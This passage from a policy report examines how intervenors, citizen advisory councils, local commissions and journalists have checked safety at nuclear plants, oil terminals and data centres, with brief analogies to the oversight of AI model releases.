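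If the two sides had been cooperating, this capture is harmful because pollution removal falls from 100 tons to 50 and the combined score falls from 6 to 5. If they had been hostile, the combined score rises from 4 to 5, but the public loses 25 tons of pollution removal and the cheating company gains an advantage over honest competitors. Ayres and Braithwaite expect the public's loss to outweigh the company's gain in many real pollution cases.

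However, some capture can be useful. A regulator that cares about a company's costs has less reason to be strict when the company is already complying. With these scores, the temptation to be strict in that case also disappears once α passes one third, so the same amount of sympathy makes the regulator fair to honest companies and soft on cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that professional norms can keep inspectors fair without making them soft, with colleagues disapproving of those who are unreasonable as well as those who give in.

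#### What the public interest group adds

A public interest group with the regulator's information can see that the regulator is tolerating evasion and go to court. A successful case moves the company to the bottom right of the table, where it pays $3 million instead of $1 million. A company that expects this again has a reason to comply.

The company could also try to win over the group, but that costs more. Suppose lobbying costs $600,000 a year for each body. Evasion saves $1 million compared with cooperation, so capturing the regulator alone is worthwhile. Capturing both the regulator and one group costs $1.2 million, which is more than the company saves. In the model, a single group that refuses to go along is enough to make the arrangement fail.

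A group's leaders might still betray its cause. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping those leaders open to challenge by giving information to all the group's members and letting rival groups compete for its seat. They do not expect most members to monitor their leaders. One of the two scholars had led an Australian consumer federation, where few people read the reports of its representatives on government committees, but enough did to remove a representative occasionally.

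A zealous group poses the opposite danger, because it might demand strictness even when the company complies. That would destroy the cooperation tripartism is supposed to protect. Some groups have an incentive to do this because they could lose members or donations if they became conciliatory.

Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding a group encourages zealotry. A group that cannot tell whether the company is complying will always want strictness, because strictness removes 125 tons instead of 100 if the company is honest and 75 instead of 50 if it is not. Better information would let the group reserve strictness for companies that cheat. But information alone is not enough, because a fully informed group would still prefer 125 tons to 100. To accept leniency toward an honest company, the group must also expect to deal with it again and care about how those dealings go.

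The evidence on zealotry is thin. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and bad enforcement may have caused the complaints. Filing a complaint is also very different from taking part in negotiations.

Weak groups may be a bigger problem than zealous ones. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on Joseph Rees's study of an American programme in which joint committees of workers and managers inspected their own workplaces. The committees solved most problems by agreement, whether or not a regulation applied. Solving problems outside the regulations was valuable because, the programme's designers thought, enforcement could prevent only 40 to 60% of injuries that led to lost working time. But in serious disputes, some managers announced what the rules required and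 the workers deferred to the managers. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want the state to pay for technical and legal help as well as granting rights.

The case for tripartism is entirely theoretical, as Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge, and they do not estimate its cost. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that giving such groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, nevertheless extended the idea to poorer countries, where non-governmental organizations might make up for regulators' lack of staff and money.

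Intervenors in NRC licensing have only some of the powers that Ayres and Braithwaite propose, because they have no formal role in the everyday dealings between a plant and its resident inspectors.

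## Did licensing intervenors make nuclear plants safer?

Intervenors made some American nuclear plants safer, mainly by forcing regulators to reopen questions they had treated as settled. They rarely discovered construction faults, and some of their longest campaigns were about whether a finished plant should run. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, so it cannot show whether contested plants later had fewer accidents than uncontested ones.

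### How intervention works

Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 establishes the right to intervene and requires a hearing on every application to build a power reactor, even if nobody objects. For decades a utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, so opponents had two chances to intervene.

A petitioner first has to show standing. In cases about building or running a reactor, the NRC usually presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles has it. The petitioner also has to get a contention admitted, which is usually harder. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the NRC expects about 15 cases a year to attract hearing requests. The agency expects to grant the requests in about 60% of those cases and expects about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing.

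A licensing board, normally one lawyer and two scientists or engineers, decides which contentions to admit. The parties then disclose relevant documents and submit written testimony. NRC staff also take part, and by then they have often reviewed the application and support it. In a formal hearing, the intervenor's lawyer can cross-examine the other side's witnesses. In an informal one, the board usually asks the questions, though the parties can suggest some. The board can reject the contention, refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

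The losing side can appeal to the commissioners who head the NRC, and then to a federal appeals court. An appeal does not automatically stop the project, because a board's decision normally takes effect at once. The court decides whether the NRC followed the law and had a reasonable basis for its decision, but does not redo the engineering.

Intervenors also cannot normally use a single plant's case to challenge a rule that covers every plant, so disputes over general rules are especially important. *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (Patel, 2026) describes a recent example, in which an appeals court upheld the NRC's use of a generic environmental analysis when renewing licences.

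### Calvert Cliffs and emergency core cooling

Intervenors' first major victory concerned the environment. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland worried about the heated water it would release into Chesapeake Bay. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had told its boards not to consider most environmental questions unless a party raised them. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC could not exclude such questions from its mandatory hearings.

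The AEC changed its rules the next year. According to NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), the official presiding over a hearing now had to weigh a plant's costs and benefits, consider reasonable alternatives and decide whether the staff's environmental review was adequate. Licensing was delayed across the country while the AEC worked to comply with the ruling. The utility still built Calvert Cliffs, which began operating in 1975. The ruling probably did more to protect rivers and bays than to improve reactor safety, but it showed that a local group could change how the AEC treated every applicant.

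The hearings on emergency core cooling dealt directly with accidents. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor can lose the water that cools its fuel, and an emergency system must supply more before the fuel melts. Nichols and Wildavsky explain in their 1987 article *Nuclear Power Regulation* that the metal tubes around the fuel can also react with water if they get hot enough, giving off hydrogen that can burn or explode.

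In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break before it could cool the model core. The AEC issued interim standards, and intervenors began to challenge them at one plant after another. To avoid repeating the same argument, the AEC held a single hearing on the standards for all plants. It began in January 1972 and took 125 days over about a year and a half.

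The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied the technical case for a coalition of about 60 intervenor groups. Its most damaging evidence came from the government's own experts. Under cross-examination, researchers at the AEC's laboratories said they lacked confidence in the calculations behind the standards. Internal memos showed that some of the AEC's regulatory staff had doubts too. Experts already knew about the problem, but the intervenors made their disagreement public, which made it much harder for the AEC's leaders to ignore.

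The final standards, adopted at the end of 1973, lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel tubes in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, limited how much of the metal could oxidize, and required cautious assumptions in the calculations. Some reactors had to run at lower power for a time, and manufacturers redesigned their fuel to use more and thinner rods, which ran cooler. This is the clearest case of intervention changing the equipment inside reactors.

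It is less clear how much danger the changes removed. Larger tests in Idaho later showed that emergency cooling worked better than the cautious calculations predicted, and in 1988 the NRC let utilities use more realistic calculations. However, the AEC did not have those results in 1973, so it was reasonable to demand a wider safety margin. The controversy also helped persuade Congress to abolish the AEC in 1974 and create the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. This may be the intervenors' most important contribution, since La Porte and Thomas later observed the influence of the NRC's inspectors at Diablo Canyon.

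### The Diablo Canyon licensing dispute

At Diablo Canyon, intervenors were right to worry about earthquakes but missed a serious error in the plant's protection against them. Pacific Gas and Electric had designed the plant without accounting for the Hosgri fault, about three miles offshore, which oil company geologists described in 1971. The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace entered the licensing case in 1973 and argued for years that the plant could not withstand an earthquake on the fault.

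The company eventually had to strengthen the plant to withstand ground shaking almost twice as severe as it had originally planned for. The intervenors were not solely responsible for this change, because the US Geological Survey had also concluded that the fault could produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. The licensing boards accepted the strengthened design, and the NRC issued a licence for low-power testing in September 1981.

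Within days, one of the company's own engineers found that the company had used the wrong drawings. The plant's two reactors are mirror images, and engineers had used a diagram of one to calculate earthquake loads in the other, so some of the new supports were in the wrong place or had the wrong strength. The NRC suspended the licence in November, and independent reviewers found many more errors. The company did not receive a full-power licence until 1984.

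Years of hearings about earthquakes had failed to reveal the mistake. The parties had argued about how strongly the ground might shake and whether the design could cope, but finding the mistake required comparing the calculations with the actual layout of the building. An intervenor with a few volunteer experts was unlikely to do that. But the intervenors used the discovery to persuade an appeal board to reopen the case and examine how the company checked its designs.

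### Shoreham and Seabrook

The disputes at Shoreham, on Long Island, and Seabrook, in New Hampshire, were largely about evacuation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required an acceptable emergency plan for the area within about 10 miles of a plant before it would allow full-power operation. State and local governments normally run evacuations, so they could delay a plant by refusing to help plan an evacuation.

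Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that people could not safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham nuclear plant, and New York's governor supported the county. The Long Island Lighting Company finished the plant anyway, but agreed in 1989 to close it before it had operated commercially. The plant cost more than $5 billion, though early estimates had been below $100 million.

At Seabrook, opponents doubted that the authorities could clear crowded beaches in summer, and Massachusetts, whose border was a few miles away, refused to submit evacuation plans. The first reactor was essentially complete in 1986 but did not receive a full-power licence until 1990. The plant's main owner had already cancelled a second reactor when it went bankrupt in 1988. Meanwhile, the NRC changed its rules to let a utility submit its own emergency plan if the authorities refused to cooperate.

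Such delays are expensive because the utility keeps paying interest on a plant that earns nothing. If a finished plant has cost $4 billion and the utility borrows at 10%, each year of waiting adds about $400 million. But intervenors were not responsible for the whole increase in cost at either plant. Both utilities built during years of high inflation and interest rates and had to meet new safety rules after Three Mile Island. New York's utility regulator found that about $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost resulted from the company's mismanagement.

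Shoreham is also hard to count as a success for safety. Closing a plant prevents accidents there, but a high-reliability organization is supposed to operate its technology safely. Other power stations also have to replace the lost electricity, and burning coal or oil to do so has its own risks.

### Evidence from wider studies and Three Mile Island

The most thorough early study of intervention, Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper's *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1974), reached rather pessimistic conclusions. Ebbin and Kasper examined several licensing cases and the core-cooling hearings. They found that citizen groups usually arrived after the utility and the AEC's staff had settled the important questions between themselves. The groups also had far less money and technical help. On this evidence, a hearing could easily be long and adversarial without much effect on the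 plant.

Officials who heard the cases were sometimes more complimentary. In a 1974 decision about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, the AEC's appeal board observed that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that came before it. The board had an interest in defending the process it was part of, but no obvious reason to flatter people who slowed its work.

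Some intervenors also obtained changes through bargaining. In 1971 opponents of the Palisades plant in Michigan dropped their challenge after the utility agreed to add cooling towers and better treatment for its radioactive liquid waste. The utility accepted these terms because it wanted to start the plant, so by threatening delay the opponents gained changes they might not have won through a ruling. Like Calvert Cliffs, however, the settlement dealt more with routine pollution than with accidents.

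The accident at Three Mile Island shows a limit of licensing hearings. Intervenors had contested the licence of the reactor that later melted, and one of their main arguments was about the chance of a large aircraft hitting it. The accident began with a routine loss of cooling water and became serious because a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood the situation. Nobody could reasonably have expected the intervenors to predict that sequence, but a hearing limited to the objections outsiders think of will miss dangers that neither they nor the experts have recognized.

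Two major investigations of the accident considered how to fix the licensing process. President Carter's commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, recommended in 1979 that licensing boards pursue any safety issue, even if no party had raised it. It also proposed an office of lawyers inside the regulator who would press safety questions at hearings and stay out of the staff's private negotiations with applicants. But it wanted to stop parties from arguing the same issues at several stages, and proposed deciding more of them before construction began.

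The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led a separate inquiry for the NRC, and his 1980 report was harsher. It called the hearings a sham if they were meant to resolve all the important safety questions in public, and it recommended public funding for intervenors. Both reports therefore supported stronger independent questioning and better-organized hearings. Ayres and Braithwaite later argued similarly in proposing tripartism.

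### Delay and paperwork

Critics of intervention argue that intervenors can delay a plant even when their objections are wrong. A weak argument can cost a utility as much as a strong one if the board takes as long to resolve it. Delay also does not deter neglect if it affects careful and careless utilities equally. This was a serious possibility in the early 1970s, because it was fairly easy to get a vague contention admitted.

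The second criticism is that hearings encourage regulators to collect paperwork instead of improving plants. Nichols and Wildavsky give the best account of how detailed rules can do this, although they do not discuss intervenors. They point out that regulators often could not measure how safe a whole reactor was, but could show that they had imposed requirements on its parts. This approach was politically defensible, and would also help an agency facing hostile lawyers.

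More requirements do not always make a plant safer. Utilities installed devices called snubbers to hold pipes still during earthquakes. An inspector told Nichols and Wildavsky that the number at some plants had risen from four to 4,000 or 5,000. The snubbers could fail, and they made pipes harder to inspect and put more stress on them during ordinary operation. Heating and cooling strained pipes far more often than earthquakes did, but had attracted much less public attention. Nichols and Wildavsky therefore doubted that anyone would relax the earthquake rules.

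The rules also took up inspectors' time. One NRC section chief, who had been responsible for two construction sites with a total of 7,500 workers, said it was impossible to look at even 1% of the work. After a leak at the Indian Point plant in New York in 1982, NRC officials admitted they had completed only about 30% of the required inspections. Nichols and Wildavsky suggest that the response to Three Mile Island may have drawn staff away from routine work. Public pressure can similarly lead a regulator to concentrate on the most controversial danger, which may not be the greatest.

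This argument does not show that intervenors caused the paperwork. Nichols and Wildavsky trace much of it to regulators who at first could not calculate overall safety, to professional codes that grew stricter, and to utilities that asked the regulator to spell out what it wanted. The argument also applies poorly to Diablo Canyon, where the earthquake fault was close and large enough to justify considerable precautions.

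The argument for intervention is that delay sometimes gave people time to find real faults. At the Byron plant in Illinois, local groups challenged the quality of the contractors' work, and in 1984 a licensing board refused to let the plant operate, the first such refusal in the industry's history. The utility got its licence later that year, after further inspections and hearings. The new inspections found the work largely sound, so the case is better evidence that intervenors could make a utility prove its claims than that they prevented an accident.

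At Shoreham in 1983, the crankshaft of an emergency diesel generator broke during testing, and other plants had generators from the same manufacturer. The county pursued the issue in the licensing case, but a test the utility would have had to run anyway revealed the fault. At Diablo Canyon, too, an insider made the crucial discovery. Critics are right that a hearing is an inefficient way to find a badly made component. Hearings were better at testing disputed assumptions, such as the calculations behind emergency cooling, and at making a company answer for a known fault.

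### Tighter and faster hearings

Since the 1980s the NRC has made hearings harder to obtain and quicker to finish. In 1989 it adopted the stricter test for contentions that it still uses. It also created a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The combined licence largely did what the Kemeny commission had suggested, by settling questions before the utility spent billions on construction. But it left opponents only a limited chance to object once the plant was finished, when they could see how well the company had built it.

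A 2004 rule made informal hearings the norm, so intervenors lost the automatic right to cross-examine in most cases. The NRC says it wanted to reduce the cost of litigation ahead of an expected wave of applications. The change was sensible for narrow technical disputes that both sides could argue in writing. Losing cross-examination mattered more where, as in the core-cooling hearings, the important evidence was what a company's or regulator's experts would admit under questioning.

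The latest changes began with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the NRC to work faster. For certain combined licences, the NRC must finish any hearings within two years of accepting the application and make its final decision within 25 months. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one can keep running. The order also requires the agency to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits alongside safety.

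The NRC's new rule on contested hearings took effect on December 3, 2026, and applies to cases announced from then on. Evidentiary hearings were supposed to take about nine months but usually took much longer, and the NRC now expects them to take about four. Petitioners still have 60 days to request a hearing in the most complex cases, but only 45 days in most renewal cases and 30 days in the simplest cases.

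| | Early 1970s | After 2004 | Cases announced since December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a contention | A reasonably specific basis | Facts or expert opinion showing a genuine dispute | No change |
| Documents | Formal requests and questioning of witnesses before the hearing | Mostly automatic disclosure, plus a file from NRC staff | Automatic disclosure, but no staff file and generally no internal text or voice messages |
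| Questioning at the hearing | Parties cross-examine witnesses | The board usually asks the questions | The board decides whether to hold an oral hearing |
| Start of the evidentiary hearing | Usually after the staff's review | Usually after the staff's review | Immediately after the board admits a contention, with some exceptions |
| Time for the board's decision | No fixed limit | Non-binding targets | 110 days in most renewal cases and 135 in the most complex, except in extraordinary circumstances |

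The final rule is more favorable to intervenors than the March proposal. Gayed reports that the NRC dropped its plan to make petitioners present more of their evidence at the start, and kept people's right to represent themselves without a lawyer. Earlier hearings could help intervenors influence a design before the NRC's staff have committed to it. But intervenors will also have to prepare faster, sometimes before the staff have finished their analysis.

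Excluding internal messages is a more worrying change. The core-cooling case depended partly on private doubts that officials had put in writing. Today, an engineer might express the same doubts in a text message. The exclusion will spare companies and the NRC some tedious searches, but it may also hide evidence that an intervenor could not get any other way.

The NRC expects the rule to save about $67 million from 2026 to 2030, roughly half of it for applicants. Gayed estimates that total spending on contested cases was $59.9 million a year before the change, including spending by applicants, petitioners and the NRC. Keeping one expensive reactor idle for a year costs far more, so the main benefit to the industry is probably faster and more predictable decisions.

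The NRC has also loosened the rules for the mandatory hearings it holds when nobody objects. In May 2026 it dropped the requirement for environmental findings that the AEC had added after Calvert Cliffs. It argued that the court had required only equal treatment of environmental and safety issues, and that its rules no longer required specific safety findings at these hearings either. ExchangeMonitor (2026) reports that a bill in Congress would abolish the uncontested hearings. The right to contest an application would remain, but there would be fewer occasions to question a project publicly if no local group had the money or knowledge to intervene.

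### Is there a hearing before the release of an AI model?

American developers don't need a licence to release an AI model, so there is no licensing hearing where outsiders can object. The company has usually decided to release the model by the time it publishes a system card. Critics can complain to officials or journalists, and someone the model harms may be able to sue, but none of this obliges the company to answer objections before release.

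A close equivalent to nuclear intervention would require an AI company to announce its plans before release and disclose its test results. Outsiders would need a way to question the people who ran the tests, and an independent official would need the power to delay the release or attach conditions to it. A public comment period alone would fall far short, because the company could ignore any objections.

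Even then, separate hearings for every model would probably repeat many of the same arguments and might finish too late to matter. The core-cooling hearings suggest that a single hearing on a question affecting the whole industry would work better. For example, a public body could examine how developers test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and hear from company researchers who think the tests are inadequate. It could then set a standard for later models, and reopen the question when new evidence showed the tests no longer worked.

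## What can local communities add to official inspection?

Local communities can keep watching a hazardous site after inspectors have moved on and politicians have lost interest, and can give its workers somewhere outside the company to take their worries. But residents with other jobs need money, documents and hired experts to do this well. Three standing bodies, in Alaska, France and California, have some of these resources, and the one in Alaska has the clearest record of getting results.

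### The Prince William Sound council

In 1987 residents of Cordova, an Alaskan fishing town, asked the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company to form a citizens' group to advise it, but the company refused. Alyeska runs the trans-Alaska oil pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez for several oil companies. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Alyeska's new president then invited local people to comment on its plan for dealing with spills. A citizens' council grew out of that invitation, and three people from the council wrote an account of these events, which Steiner (1994) circulated in *Proposal to establish a nationwide network of Regional Citizen Advisory Councils*.

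The members soon wanted a more permanent arrangement and insisted on independence from Alyeska, access to its facilities, guaranteed yearly funding and a contract that would last as long as the pipeline operated. The company accepted these terms in February 1990. According to the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC), in *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*, the company has no right to "any degree of control" over the council.

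Congress backed the arrangement in law later that year with the Oil Pollution Act. In the Act's findings, now in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, Congress cited a widespread belief that complacency in industry and government had contributed to the spill, and that involving local citizens was one way to combat it. Congress made the council purely advisory and barred it from suing anyone except over contracts, but protected its funding. If Alyeska's contract lapsed, the Act's default rules would apply, under which the companies' spill plans remain approved only while the companies fund a council.

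Alyeska paid the council about $4.27 million in the 2025 financial year, according to PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025). That is slightly less than the original $2 million a year would be after adjusting for inflation. The money pays for staff, outside experts and support for five volunteer technical committees. Nineteen organizations, including towns, fishing groups and Alaska Native groups, choose the board. Every morning the staff receive Alyeska's reports on tanker schedules and available spill-response vessels. They also observe spill drills, and the council has tested mussels and sediment for oil since 1993.

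The council's most important recent work began when current and former employees brought it their safety concerns. In early 2022 snow and ice had damaged vents on the terminal's oil tanks, and 12 of the 14 tanks leaked vapour. The council hired Billie Garde, a specialist in safety culture who had previously consulted for Alyeska. According to PWSRCAC's *Report raises concerns about safety at the Valdez Marine Terminal*, Garde let the employees remain anonymous. They described inadequate staffing, equipment and reporting systems, and pressure to cut budgets.

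In April 2023, Garde concluded in *Assessment of Risks and Safety Culture at Alyeska's Valdez Marine Terminal* that the terminal posed an unacceptable safety risk. Many workers thought a serious incident was imminent, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Report says safety culture at Valdez Marine Terminal presents unacceptable risk* (2023). The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC) had capped the contract for the assessment at $55,000, according to its *Addressing Risks and Safety Culture at the VMT*. That is little more than 1% of what the council now receives from Alyeska in a year.

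Alyeska responded by hiring outside auditors, reviewing its backlog of postponed maintenance, changing how it ranked the risks of repair jobs and training its supervisors. PWSRCAC's *Two years later* says the company has made many improvements, but adds that it has lost experienced staff and that employees are still reporting concerns. This is good evidence that the council changed what the company did, but weaker evidence that the terminal became safer, because much of it comes from Alyeska's own reports to the council. Garde has since recommended that the council develop performance indicators to judge progress more objectively.

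The council also noticed that official inspection was weakening. Twelve federal and state agencies coordinate their oversight of the pipeline and terminal through a Joint Pipeline Office. Until 2004 they shared a building and published reports on their joint monitoring, but they began cutting back in 2005. The council warned Congress about this in April 2023, and Alaska's two senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate. GAO's *Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (2025) found that the agencies' responsibilities needed clarifying and reported concerns about possible gaps in oversight, especially at the terminal. This is fire-alarm oversight much as McCubbins and Schwartz described it, except that the warning came from a group with paid staff who had followed the agencies for decades.

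### Advice without power

The council can pursue an issue for years, but it cannot force anyone to resolve it. Buried liners around the terminal's oil tanks are meant to stop spills from reaching groundwater. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in these liners, which are now almost 50 years old. The council has pressed the state regulator about them since 2019 and paid for research on how to find holes under several feet of gravel without digging. The regulator has given Alyeska until November 2028 to finish checking the liners.

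The council's access to information is also limited. After a fire near one of the tanks in August 2023, the council asked Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the investigation report. It still had not received a copy in November 2025, according to PWSRCAC.

Because of its contract with Alyeska, the council also lacks some useful rights. Under the Act's default rules, federal agencies would have to consult a citizens' council before taking significant action on the terminal's permits. A joint body of industry and government officials would have to explain in writing, within five days, why it had rejected the council's advice. But the Act treats the contract as a substitute for these requirements, so the council has secure funding but relies on agencies' willingness to listen.

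The council had little influence in August 2026, when the federal Bureau of Land Management began reviewing whether to let the pipeline operate for another 30 years. The Cordova Times' *Some Cordovans express concern over 30-year Alaska Pipeline renewal* (2026) reports that the bureau allowed 15 days for public comment. The council asked for 30, and the bureau added a week. The council also may comment only on the terminal and tankers, which excludes most of the 800-mile pipeline.

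Congress modelled Alaska's regional citizens' advisory councils on the arrangement at Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Scotland's Shetland Islands. The elected Shetland council was the harbour authority and controlled the building and operation of jetties, whereas in Alaska state and federal agencies hold those powers. In *The Potential Benefits of a Regional Citizens' Advisory Council*, Lewis (2026), a maritime lawyer, argues that the Alaskan councils' only "teeth" are their appeals to local public opinion. Lewis still wants a council for the Gulf of Mexico, where a proposal made after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill never became law.

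When the Coast Guard certifies the council, it also considers how far the council builds "cooperation rather than confrontation" with industry and government. Cooperation is reasonable to want from a partner, but this criterion could discourage the council from confronting either of them when it should.

### France's local commissions and the Diablo Canyon committee

France has a local information commission (CLI) at every major nuclear site. The government encouraged them from 1981, and a 2006 law on nuclear transparency made them compulsory. Local politicians sit on them alongside environmental groups, trade unions and technical experts. Operators and regulators must give a commission the documents it needs. It can order its own studies and environmental measurements, and since 2015 its members have had the right to visit the site.

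The French commissions have stronger rights than the Alaskan council but far less money. The nuclear regulator's grants to them have totaled roughly €1 million a year, or about €30,000 each, although local governments also contribute. Few can therefore keep engineers on staff, but some have still obtained independent advice. In 1989 the commission at Fessenheim, near the German border, had scientists from outside the industry examine the first ten-year safety inspection of the local reactor. Such a review is valuable even if it finds nothing wrong, because it gives residents a second opinion on the operator's safety case.

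The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee came out of the 1988 settlement of a financial dispute between Pacific Gas and Electric and the state. The settlement rewarded the company for keeping the plant running and created the committee to watch for harm to safety. The governor, the attorney general and the head of the state energy commission each appoint one of its three members, and the company's customers pay for it through their bills.

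The committee's members are specialists in nuclear power rather than representatives of the neighbours, and they hire technical consultants. They can obtain company documents, visit the plant, and question its managers at public meetings nearby. The committee cannot order repairs, but the company responds to its recommendations in writing. In 2013, when California was considering whether the plant should stop using seawater for cooling, the committee reviewed how the alternatives might affect nuclear safety, which an environmental agency could easily have overlooked. The committee did not have to win a case to keep its access, unlike the intervenors who fought the plant's licence.

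### Panels run by companies

Many chemical companies run their own community panels. The American industry promoted them through Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme it adopted in 1988, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company typically pays for the panel, helps choose its members and decides what to show them. Such a panel can deal well with smells, sirens and lorry routes, since the company wants to know what annoys its neighbours. It is much less suited to exposing something the company wants to hide, because the company can withhold documents or close the panel.

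King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that chemical companies in the wider Responsible Care programme were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members. The study did not test the panels separately, so they may have done some good. But it suggests that joining a programme without penalties was not enough to make companies improve.

Alyeska's first citizens' committee was almost a company panel. It became more useful because its members negotiated for their independence within a year of the spill, when the company badly needed public goodwill. A community that waits until public anger fades will probably get worse terms.

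### Can mistrust be useful?

Companies often hope to gain public trust through community bodies. Managers in mining and energy speak of earning a "social licence to operate", the local community's informal acceptance of a project. Lehtonen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Trust, mistrust and distrust as blind spots of Social Licence to Operate* that too much trust can be harmful. They distinguish mistrust, an uncertainty about the other side that good conduct could still resolve, from distrust, a conviction that the other side is untrustworthy.

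Finland and Sweden plan to bury nuclear waste in copper canisters of almost identical design. In Sweden, scientists and campaigners argued publicly about whether the copper might corrode too soon, and government funding helped environmental groups publicize independent research. Swedish towns near the proposed site also reviewed the safety case themselves. In Finland there was little debate, and local leaders left the question to the regulator. Some people in the Finnish industry regretted the lack of criticism, because withstanding it would have made the project more credible.

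Surveys found that 86% of local people in Sweden trusted the project's safety despite the scrutiny. In Finland 82% trusted the regulator, but an older survey found that only 41% of local people trusted the safety of the repository itself. The surveys asked different questions in different years, so the gap may be misleading. The cases do show that people in a quiet community may have doubts that nobody has asked about, but they don't show that Swedish waste will be safer.

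Local jobs are one reason people stay quiet. The Finnish host town, Eurajoki, depended heavily on the nuclear industry and was competing with another town for the repository, so it made modest demands. The two Swedish candidates also depended economically on nuclear sites, but they bargained together and largely dictated terms. Lehtonen and colleagues also cite opponents in Finland and France who said their neighbours shunned them. A local body is therefore likely to be more candid if some of its members don't depend on the plant, as with the fishermen in Prince William Sound.

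The case for outright distrust is weaker. Lehtonen and colleagues observe that opponents of a French waste repository have started farms and small businesses in a declining region, and that their distrust raises basic questions about nuclear power. This may be good for local democracy, but it does little to check the repository's engineering. In *Social Distrust*, Tuler and Kasperson (2010) warn that very high distrust can halt a waste programme, while very high trust tempts managers to make decisions in private. They recommend designing institutions that can work even when people distrust them. The Alaskan council fits this description fairly well, since its funding and access do not depend on whether it and Alyeska trust each other.

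### The neighbours of data centres

AI developers also have neighbours, because they train and run their models in data centres that use a lot of electricity and often water. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data centre projects between late March and June 2025. That August, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its water and power use. The developer then proposed a version outside the city that would use much less water.

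Outsiders can sometimes catch a company doing more than it has admitted. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to help power the computers that train its Grok models. It had applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but in spring 2025 environmental lawyers used an aerial thermal camera and found more than 30 running. The county approved 15 that July. Days later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X, which residents could not have foreseen from what they had learned about the turbines.

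The main objections in these disputes were about electricity bills, water, noise, pollution and property values, not about how a company tests its models, who can steal them or how its staff use them before release. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress to halt new data centres, mainly because of the threat to the economy, environment, climate and water supplies. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium the same month, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. That reason is closer to a concern about AI safety, but Sanders is a national politician, and he proposed halting construction to slow the whole industry, not to inspect a particular model.

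Local permits and satellite pictures help people who study AI estimate how much computing power a company is building, and so roughly how large a model it could train. They cannot show what the model can do or whether its safeguards work.

A town would also struggle to demand that information. American local governments can generally attach conditions to a building permit only if they relate to the effects of the development, so a town could much more easily require quieter fans than the results of a biological weapons test. The town would also have no special claim to those results, because a faulty AI model could harm people anywhere, most of whom live far from the building where the company trained it. In Prince William Sound, by contrast, an oil spill would hurt the people who fish there, and they choose some of the council's members.

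## How well does journalism detect safety failures in hazardous industries?

Journalists seldom discover a hidden safety failure on their own. Usually someone inside the organization notices it, and the journalist makes it harder for managers and officials to ignore. Whether anyone fixes it depends on people with more power than a reporter. Statistical studies suggest that publicity also makes companies more careful to avoid ordinary violations, but the studies cannot show whether publicity prevents disasters.

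### Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, on the Connecticut coast. When a reactor stops for refuelling, workers move used fuel into a deep pool of water, where it continues to give off heat. The longer they wait to move it, the less heat it adds to the pool. The safety analysis for Unit 1 assumed they would wait 150 hours after shutdown before moving part of the fuel, and 250 hours before moving all of it.

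The NRC's *EA-96-151* (1999), an enforcement letter to the company, lists ten refuelling shutdowns between 1974 and 1991 in which workers began moving the whole core too early. In seven, they began before even 150 hours had passed. The pool's own cooling equipment could not always handle the heat, so operators connected a second cooling system without written procedures.

The issue came up inside the company in June 1992, and one of its engineers, George Galatis, pursued it for years. In October 1993, the company told the NRC about a possible problem, but described a hypothetical case and left out the dates when workers had actually moved fuel early. In August 1995, Galatis and We the People, a non-profit group that helped nuclear whistleblowers, petitioned the NRC to act, accusing the company of knowingly violating its licence for about 20 years.

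That December, the NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency itself, reported that the resident inspectors had been unfamiliar with the relevant parts of the plant's safety report and had not realized that routinely moving the full core was inconsistent with it.

Eric Pooley, a reporter at Time magazine, brought the story to a national audience. He became convinced of Galatis's integrity at a We the People fundraiser, according to Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*. Time put the story on its cover in March 1996, almost four years after the issue first came up inside the company.

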